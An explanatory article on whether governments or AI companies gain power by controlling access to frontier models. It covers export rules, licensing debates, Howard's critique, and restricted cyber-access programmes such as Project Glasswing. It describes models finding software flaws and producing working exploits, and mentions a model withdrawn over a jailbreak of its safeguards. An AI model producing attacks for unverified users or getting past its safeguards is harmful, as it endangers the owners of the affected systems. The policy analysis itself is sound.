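# Who gains power when access to advanced AI is controlled: governments or the companies that build it

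## What is a gatekeeper of AI?

A gatekeeper of AI is a person or body whose permission someone else needs before building, releasing or using an AI model. Gatekeepers include companies, which decide who may use the models they have built, and governments, which can forbid a sale, an export or a release. In 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, offered a new model only to organisations it had picked. Two months later, the US government forced Anthropic to take two other models offline. A gatekeeper has some power over everyone who needs its permission. People disagree about whether that power is more dangerous when held by governments or by companies, partly because "concentration of power" can mean more than one thing.

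### Frontier models and how people reach them

The models in dispute are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or working on software problems. To make one, a developer processes enormous amounts of data on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then refines the result for particular uses. The product is a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is why much of the argument about control is about who holds the weights.

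Few organisations can afford to build frontier AI systems. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms are building them. They also explain why lawmakers find the frontier hard to define. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. The month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that gains much of its ability from reasoning for longer when it answers a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

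The US government has since tried a different test. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified assessment of models' cybersecurity capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

Frontier models are either closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, so others can use it only through the developer's service, either in a chat application or through an interface that lets their own software send requests. The developer can watch what users ask, block some requests and close accounts. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot take back such a release. A hosting site can delete its copy, but other copies remain,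 and a determined user can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

### Why developers withhold some models

The most obvious reason to withhold a model is that the same ability can be used for opposite purposes. Some software mistakes let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. A model that finds these mistakes helps the software's maintainers fix them, but it helps attackers just as much.

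*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how little separates defensive and offensive uses of the model. Researchers at Anthropic gave it a program's source code and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check the guess, and wrote a report that included a working demonstration of the attack. A maintainer can use that demonstration to confirm that the flaw is real, and an attacker can use it to exploit the flaw. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a stranger crash a machine over the network. In a separate test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained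 it for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer cannot easily leave it out of a model that is good at programming.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but they worry about the period before defenders catch up. The usual response is staged release, which means giving a model to a few chosen users first and to others later or never. Organisations that get access before the public are called trusted partners. OpenAI was already using the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, a much weaker model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the London defence institute RUSI.

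### Where someone can require permission

A gatekeeper can control access to AI at several points between the chip factory and the user. The earliest is the sale of chips. Frontier models need advanced chips, so a state that controls chip sales can affect developers outside its borders. The United States does this through export control, a legal power to stop a technology from reaching foreign countries or foreign nationals. The US Commerce Department approved the shipment of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million for which sellers had sought permission, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Sellers also have some control. The chip designer Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China even though it held some licences.

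In November 2026 the department extended its control from the chips to the computing that people do on them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there might pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for customers with US headquarters.

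The next point is training, which is mostly the company's own decision. No US federal law requires a developer to ask permission before training a model. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require this (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025). But a developer that rents computing power depends on its cloud provider. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) would count this form of control among the ways AI shifts power without acting on its own.

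*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that a cloud provider may decide, in practice, who gets computing resources at all. The US government has some control over access too. Under the November rule, a supplier also needs a licence when someone uses rented computing power to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

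Once a model exists, its developer decides whether to publish the weights. Unlike most decisions about access, publication can't be undone, so a government that wanted to control it would have to act before the release. In the United States, the government would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher expect the government to win because they think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

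A developer that keeps the weights can instead offer the model as a service and set the release date, price and terms. Governments have begun to seek access before release. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the US government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. RUSI considers it an important difference that the European office acts under a published statute while the American threshold is secret.

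The last permission is granted to individual users. Companies run their own schemes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which admits security specialists. RUSI reports that some researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. The state can also take part. The executive order invites developers to choose trusted partners together with the government, and the June order against Anthropic distinguished between users by nationality.

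### Licensing

The United States has a standing system of licences only for chips and the computing power they provide. Licensing the models themselves would mean that nobody could train, release or use a model without official permission. Mark and Scher use three existing US regulators to explain how this might work.

The Food and Drug Administration controls medicines. A company must take a new drug through laboratory studies and then trials in people before the agency reviews the evidence, and the agency keeps watching for harm after the drug goes on sale. An AI regulator that worked this way would deal with companies at every stage of a model's development.

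The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its production. The government created the agency in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher doubt that it is safe to wait for a disaster before regulating AI.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permissions to build a nuclear plant and to operate it. The plant must also have features that prevent accidents. A comparable rule for AI might require isolating the computers that hold a model and guarding its weights against theft.

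The comparison with aircraft is useful but limited, because an aircraft that never leaves its hangar poses little danger to the public, whereas a company's staff can misuse an unreleased model, or an adversary can steal it. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, therefore prefers regular checks on the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, to a single check before release, as she told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

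Under de facto licensing, developers wait for official permission although no law requires it. The executive order expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing, but a company may still wait for approval if it fears what the government could do to it otherwise.

### Two measures of concentration

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, defines power centralisation to include the build-up of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and the unequal benefits that result.

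One example in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three large AI companies selling data to a government, which uses it for surveillance. The example fairly describes a bad outcome, but it doesn't help much in comparing gatekeepers. For that purpose, concentration of power is better understood as a situation in which a few people can make decisions for many others, who cannot refuse, replace or correct them.

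Two separate measures follow from this. The first is the number of bodies whose approval is enough by itself. A customer has four chances if four companies each sell a suitable model, but only one if four agencies must all sign the same form, since any of them can refuse. This count can overstate how many independent options a customer has. Marciniak observes that models from different firms may run on the same cloud or depend on the same chip supplier, in which case a single refusal by that provider can block access to several models.

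The other measure is discretion, the freedom to decide a case without publishing criteria, giving reasons or allowing an appeal. Many business complaints about Washington in 2026 were about this discretion. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

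Marciniak's test for when a powerful provider threatens people's rights uses both measures. Size alone is not enough to meet it, and the danger is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it decides and have nowhere to take a complaint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly pairs a proposal for a joint project of the United States and its allies, which would cut the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", with a call for oversight by Congress and the courts to prevent misuse.

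Suppose a hospital wants to use a restricted model to search its own software for flaws. In one country, a single agency decides. It must apply published criteria, answer within 30 days and give reasons, and the hospital can appeal to a court. In another country, four companies offer such models, and each may refuse without explanation. Power is more concentrated in the first country if we count the gatekeepers, but in the second if we measure their discretion.

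Which hospital is better off depends on facts that neither measure captures, such as whether the companies decide independently. Suppose each of the four companies refuses one hospital in five. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, so the hospital has little need for a right of appeal. If all four rely on the same private blacklist, the chance is still one in five, and a hospital listed by mistake may never find out why it was refused. The agency might also refuse one in five, but it would explain its decision and the hospital could contest it. A real agency, however, may publish no criteria and hear no appeals, in which case it does badly on both measures.

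### The dispute

The best case for government control is that a firm that profits from releasing a model should not judge whether the release is safe, and that a government at least answers to the voters who would bear the harm. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that, as in sport, the referee must not belong to a team. The best case for company control is that a customer refused by one firm can try another, while a government can use the law to block access to every firm's models at once, for secret reasons.

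People who distrust government control warn of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the most powerful of the firms it is meant to restrain. Those who distrust the companies reply that a handful of firms under the same commercial pressure may not offer much choice. Toner would give neither governments nor companies full control. She wants a government agency with enough technical skill to examine what companies build and how they test it, and she would require the companies to show that they are not taking unreasonable risks.

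## How does control over access become power?

Controlling access gives a gatekeeper power only when other people need what it controls and can't easily get it elsewhere. Such a gatekeeper can refuse access, put some users ahead of others, attach conditions to use, see new abilities before anyone else, and watch what users do.

### The five powers

The simplest way to use control over access as power is to refuse access. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release, over a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that three days had been long enough for many users to miss the model once it was gone. A gatekeeper also gains power without refusing anyone, because people who fear losing access will try to please it.

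Controlling access to a model gives less power when users can switch to one nearly as good. The research group Epoch AI merges scores from many tests into one index of general ability. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, scored 161.7, so most people who lost Fable 5 could switch to something almost as good. But some users can lose more than an overall score suggests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra came first overall but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, so a programmer cut off from Anthropic would have lost more than a mathematician. Users also can't switch if a government blocks every model at once.

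Whoever controls access can also decide who gets it first. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to any paying subscriber. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations that want it for cybersecurity or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

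Suppose two security firms compete for the same clients and only one has access to a restricted security model. That firm finds flaws the other misses and wins the contracts. It then has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer, which has gained an ally without paying for one. Access loses its value as a favour once the developer releases the model to everyone or a rival offers an equally good one. In the week that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model. Nobody needs OpenAI's approval to run Baidu's model, although a cheap general model may be a poor substitute for a strong security model.

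A gatekeeper can influence the users it accepts by setting conditions on access. Anyone who wanted Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Decrypt's *Fable bodied* reported that some users complained this would turn European companies, which must obey the EU's privacy law, into a "permanent underclass". The phrase is overheated, but the complaint is partly sound because the same rule can burden one group the most.

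Some conditions of access are hidden from customers. A June 2026 newsletter, *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, reported that Fable 5 "no longer silently degrades", which implies that some users had earlier received weaker answers without knowing it. Customers who have an alternative will leave when the drawbacks of the terms outweigh the value of access, but they can't leave over a term they don't know about.

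The developer also learns what a model can do before anyone outside the company. It can use this head start to repair its own software, plan products or build the next model. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in autumn 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The estimate concerned an internal model newer than the one Anthropic was about to sell.

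Governments can also find out what a model can do before others do, and they can stop others from finding out. In June 2026 the US government told CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing evaluations, according to thezvi's *AI #172*. If the centre keeps testing, officials will know things about a model that its buyers don't. Outside testers limit this advantage when they are free to publish, and so do rivals, who often build similar abilities a few months later.

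Finally, whoever runs a closed model receives every request that users send to it. The operator can use these requests to spot criminals, but also to learn what a competitor is designing or which flaws a bank has found in its own systems. A government that obtains the records learns the same things. This information also strengthens the other powers, because whoever controls access can't enforce conditions or pick out the right users to refuse without knowing what people do. Privacy law sets some limits, as does the option of running an open-weight model on one's own machines, where the developer doesn't see the requests.

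A rival supplier weakens an AI company's power to refuse access, favour some customers or impose conditions. It does much less to weaken the power a company gets from seeing new models first and watching how customers use them. A hospital that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI is no longer bound by Anthropic's terms, but OpenAI now receives its requests, and both companies still know their unreleased models better than the hospital does.

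### What a head start is worth

Seeing models first is the easiest of the five powers to measure. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the US government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that had set a record on release since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. It found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model.

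If the best score rises by r points a year, a head start of d days gives a lead of r × d/365 points. At the current pace of 14 points a year, 30 days gives a lead of about 1.2 points (14 × 30/365).

That 1.2-point lead is small. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model on 5 February 2026, and their scores differed by the same amount. So a government that used its full 30 days would be about as far ahead of everyone else as one leading company was ahead of another that day. The lead is also smaller than the measurement uncertainty, since Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

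A larger gap opened in November 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. At 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is a single data point and report that Epoch had just changed its scoring method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Lee had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166, so the figure for the previous record depends on when one looks it up.

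According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models by the end of November, and they scored similarly to Anthropic's on most of the tests OpenAI chose to publish, at much lower prices. Four months of progress therefore didn't give Anthropic a four-month lead. The trend measures how fast the best public model improves. Competitors also have unreleased models, so it doesn't measure how far behind they are.

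The value of a delay depends heavily on the pace of progress:

| Pace of progress | Points a year | Value of a 30-day head start | Time needed to gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before long reasoning | 6 | 0.5 points | 10 months |
| Since September 2024 | 14 | 1.2 points | 4.3 months |
| Ten times the current pace | 140 | 11.5 points | 13 days |

The last row is hypothetical. If progress became ten times faster, a rule written to give officials a modest preview would, with no change in its wording, put them 11.5 points ahead, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A legislature that sets a review period in days therefore can't know in advance how much power it is granting, and it might do better to revisit the period as the pace changes.

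METR's estimate for Anthropic is far below ten. If the index rose 1.9 times faster, 30 days would be worth 2.2 points, and at three times faster, about 3.5. Even these figures are probably too high. Speeding up research doesn't speed up gains in ability by as much, since experiments still need chips and time. The current 14 points a year also already includes whatever help the companies have been getting from their own models.

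The sum also leaves out most of what matters politically, because index points don't measure political power. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The value of a lead depends on who holds it. A month's lead in finding software flaws could be valuable to a spy agency and nearly worthless to a ministry of agriculture. The holder also needs staff, computing power and something to use the model on. Some writers fear that a big enough lead could help a small group seize a state, but the calculation does not show how big that lead would have to be.

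### Howard's argument against licensing

The worry that safety rules would create this kind of power is older than any of these models. Jeremy Howard (2023), who co-founded the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, set it out that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper written partly by people with ties to OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority to enforce them, possibly by licensing the release of models and even their development.

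Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will do no harm. No manufacturer, for example, can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on guaranteed safety must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

The people who run the service still have the whole model. They can retrain it for new tasks, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. Licensing increases that advantage, because newcomers need permission to catch up. Howard thought the board granting permission might become the most powerful group in the world. The companies would also know more about their models than the governments trying to restrain them.

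Outsiders would not accept this for long. Large firms and states could train their own models, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million. Others would turn to bribery, blackmail or theft, since weights are easy to copy. Ambitious people would seek jobs inside the companies or the government departments that make the decisions. The strongest models would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while everyone who obeyed the law would have only the narrow service.

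To prevent this, the state would have to guard data centres and eventually monitor personal computers too. Howard expected volunteers to be able to train large models together over the internet, using the graphics chips in ordinary gaming computers.

Howard then argues that very large differences in power are unstable and have historically led to violence and to the subjection of whole societies. A fight over the models might cause the catastrophe that licensing was supposed to prevent, and the arrangement would be hard to undo.

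Howard thinks licensing would be an unnecessary but bearable mistake if AI stops improving. He thinks licensing becomes dangerous only if AI grows extremely powerful, which is the case its supporters have in mind.

Howard would regulate the use of AI models but not their development. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need checks in advance. He thinks the models should be open, because most people mean well and would use them to find and fix dangers.

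### What defenders of licensing reply

The researchers behind the white paper knew that licensing could concentrate power, and several had written about that danger, but they judged some licensing to be worth the risk. Their side's strongest challenge to Howard is to ask what should happen if a particular model turns out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard rejects the comparison, arguing that copying software is "sharing" and that "proliferation" is a word for nuclear weapons. He may be right about most models, but nobody can recall published weights, and his argument doesn't address what to do if he is wrong about one of them.

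Defenders also doubt that rules on use are enough. The white paper argued that a developer often can't predict what a model will be able to do, so somebody has to test it before release. It said that rules for particular industries would help but would probably miss some of the most severe risks. Howard answers that a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it, and that whoever misuses it should be liable. Liability works well against a careless hospital, but badly against someone who doesn't expect to survive the attack or who does more damage than they could ever pay for.

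Another reply is that Howard expects too much of licensing. The case against it depends on the word "ensure", and no licence can ensure that a model will never do harm. But drug regulators can't ensure that of medicines either. They refuse the worst ones and monitor the rest, and AI licensing could be worth having if it did the same.

Howard's claim that weights are too easy to copy for control to work is also in tension with the claim that control will leave a few people with overwhelming power. If copies spread as easily as Howard suggests, many people will soon have them and the imbalance will shrink. If they don't, control works better than Howard allows. Both claims can hold only if weights leak to rich people and criminals but to hardly anyone else.

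### How the argument has held up

Howard was right that few companies would hold the strongest models. Every model that has set a record on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 in March 2023 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But this happened without licensing, since the cost of training was enough to keep most competitors out. Licensing might make the concentration worse, for instance by protecting the leading firms, but rejecting licences won't remove it.

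The evidence partly supports the claim that insiders have a great advantage. METR's estimate supports it, as do internal models that are ahead of the public ones. But Howard expected the public to get a version "vastly" weaker than the original, and that hasn't happened. Fable 5.2, the version with strong safeguards, set the November record. For most work, the restrictions seem to make little difference. In cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic reserves the less restricted version for approved organisations, the gap may be as wide as Howard feared.

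The evidence so far gives less support to the prediction about volunteers with gaming computers. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained in 2024 on machines spread across several continents, scored 100 on the index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released two months earlier, scored 137. Later projects might do better, but this one early attempt suggests that control over large data centres matters more than Howard thought.

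Controlled abilities do spread by other routes. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview partly because it was so good at attacking software such as Firefox. By November Epoch's researchers had used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to break into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues report. The tests differed, since GLM 5.3 worked from fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. Still, Anthropic's control over a dangerous skill lasted months rather than years. It is harder to judge whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights, as Howard predicted, because a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft.

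Howard also thought that the companies might become more powerful than any state. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's newest model off the market in three days, without a licensing board. That counts against the prediction, at least for now and for a company based in the US. Howard expected officials to depend on the companies and defer to them, and the removal suggests that the essay paid too little attention to the state's own power to control access.

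The essay's advice not to hurry now looks weaker. Howard wrote, "We have time," citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. That date is still far off, but a year after the essay, the index began to rise more than twice as fast as before.

The final step, from a large imbalance to violence, has not been tested. Anthropic complied when the US government ordered Fable 5 offline, but that model was less than a point better than its nearest rival. Howard's prediction is about a much larger gap. Progress at a pace like that in the last row of the table could produce one, and nobody has yet seen how a government, a company or a foreign rival would behave if it were that far behind.

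## What have companies done with control over access?

The first well-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. It released the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The dangers that led companies to restrict models in 2026 were much easier to demonstrate.

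### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

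Using the model took little skill or money. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working attack by morning. The thousand attempts that uncovered the old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the company had no safeguards that could reliably block dangerous answers. It planned to develop them on a weaker model and eventually offer models of Mythos Preview's class to everyone. Until then, it would give access to organisations whose software many others rely on, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

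Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement. It chose the members itself, though maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme.

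Members could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had included few of these.

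That brought Glasswing's total to about 200. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing had reached no more than one in a thousand of them. The criterion excluded small firms whose failure would ruin only their own customers, independent researchers who maintained no important software, and institutions in most of the world's countries. Little is known about who asked to join and was refused.

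### From invitation to application

Outsiders got a model of the same class as Mythos fairly quickly, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with safeguards against dangerous uses. A US government order soon interrupted access to it. Security specialists who needed the less restricted Mythos models had to wait until October unless they worked for a chosen organisation.

Anthropic has run a Cyber Verification Program since April, at first only for models weaker than Mythos. Approval could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, described a researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning and whom Anthropic approved that afternoon. On 6 October Anthropic extended the programme to Mythos models and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements.

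The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to test them. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks but has been running late because of demand.

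Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline. Members of Glasswing moved into this tier.

These rules are an improvement on April, when outsiders could only guess how to get access. They are less generous to people Anthropic turns down or removes. A rejected applicant may try again after seven days with better evidence, but the rules mention no appeal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

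Independent researchers, however skilled, can use only the lowest tier, which lets them confirm a flaw but not develop attack tools. A security firm that wants to use the programme for its clients needs a second approval for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers send their own requests to the model. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic therefore decides when some of its competitors may build on its best security model. Nobody has shown that it has refused a competitor unfairly, but a firm that suspected this would have to complain to Anthropic itself.

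### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Glasswing. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI added higher tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. That month OpenAI also limited a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to defenders it had verified. Both individuals and organisations can apply.

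According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor is broad enough to fit almost any decision. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login key tied to a physical device. Those without one return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

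OpenAI's terms for organisations may deter small ones. If someone misuses an organisation's login details and a third party sues, the organisation must cover OpenAI's losses, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. A large bank can bear that risk more easily than a three-person consultancy.

OpenAI used another programme, Daybreak Access, to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI delayed the model for more testing. On 3 September it gave access to a limited set of organisations and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows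 that Amazon was selling the model to its cloud customers five days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that people on OpenAI's free and cheapest plans would get no access.

At the end of September, OpenAI withheld a model from everyone. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 would probably be late as a result.

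Google was the least open of the three at first. In July it reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners without publishing selection criteria or a date for wider release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program for a newer security model. Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that Fairwind already had more than 650 partners. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and their "record of ethical operations", according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may not share or resell access.

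Fairwind partners were also the first to get Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, on 30 September (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google planned to give these cybersecurity defenders and its own staff a version without the cyber safeguards. Paying customers would get the model later, while Google adjusted the safeguards based on early testers' feedback.

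Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) gives examples of the benefits of early access. Google had already used Argon to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centres. Argon had also found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Withholding these details is normal while a flaw is still open, but it means that hospitals outside the programme can't tell whether their patients are at risk.

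| Restricted model or programme | Published criteria | After a refusal | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | None for the public, which had to wait | Not applicable | 9 months |
| Mythos Preview, through Glasswing | A general description of the members | No known appeal | Never released to the public; a safeguarded model of the same class followed in 2 months |
| Mythos models, through the Cyber Verification Program | Detailed, for each tier | New application after 7 days | Continuing |
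| OpenAI's security models, through Trusted Access for Cyber | Broad factors | No known appeal | Continuing |
| GPT-6 Astra, through Daybreak | No known criteria | No known appeal | 5 days; longer for the strongest cyber abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon, through Fairwind | Priority groups and security conditions | No known appeal | From 30 September, with paying customers to follow |

### What the partners fixed

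A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times the usual number of fixes. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total.

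It said Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that the model rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest were like those, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

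The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower fix rate because it counts flaws of every severity. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, or about 6%.

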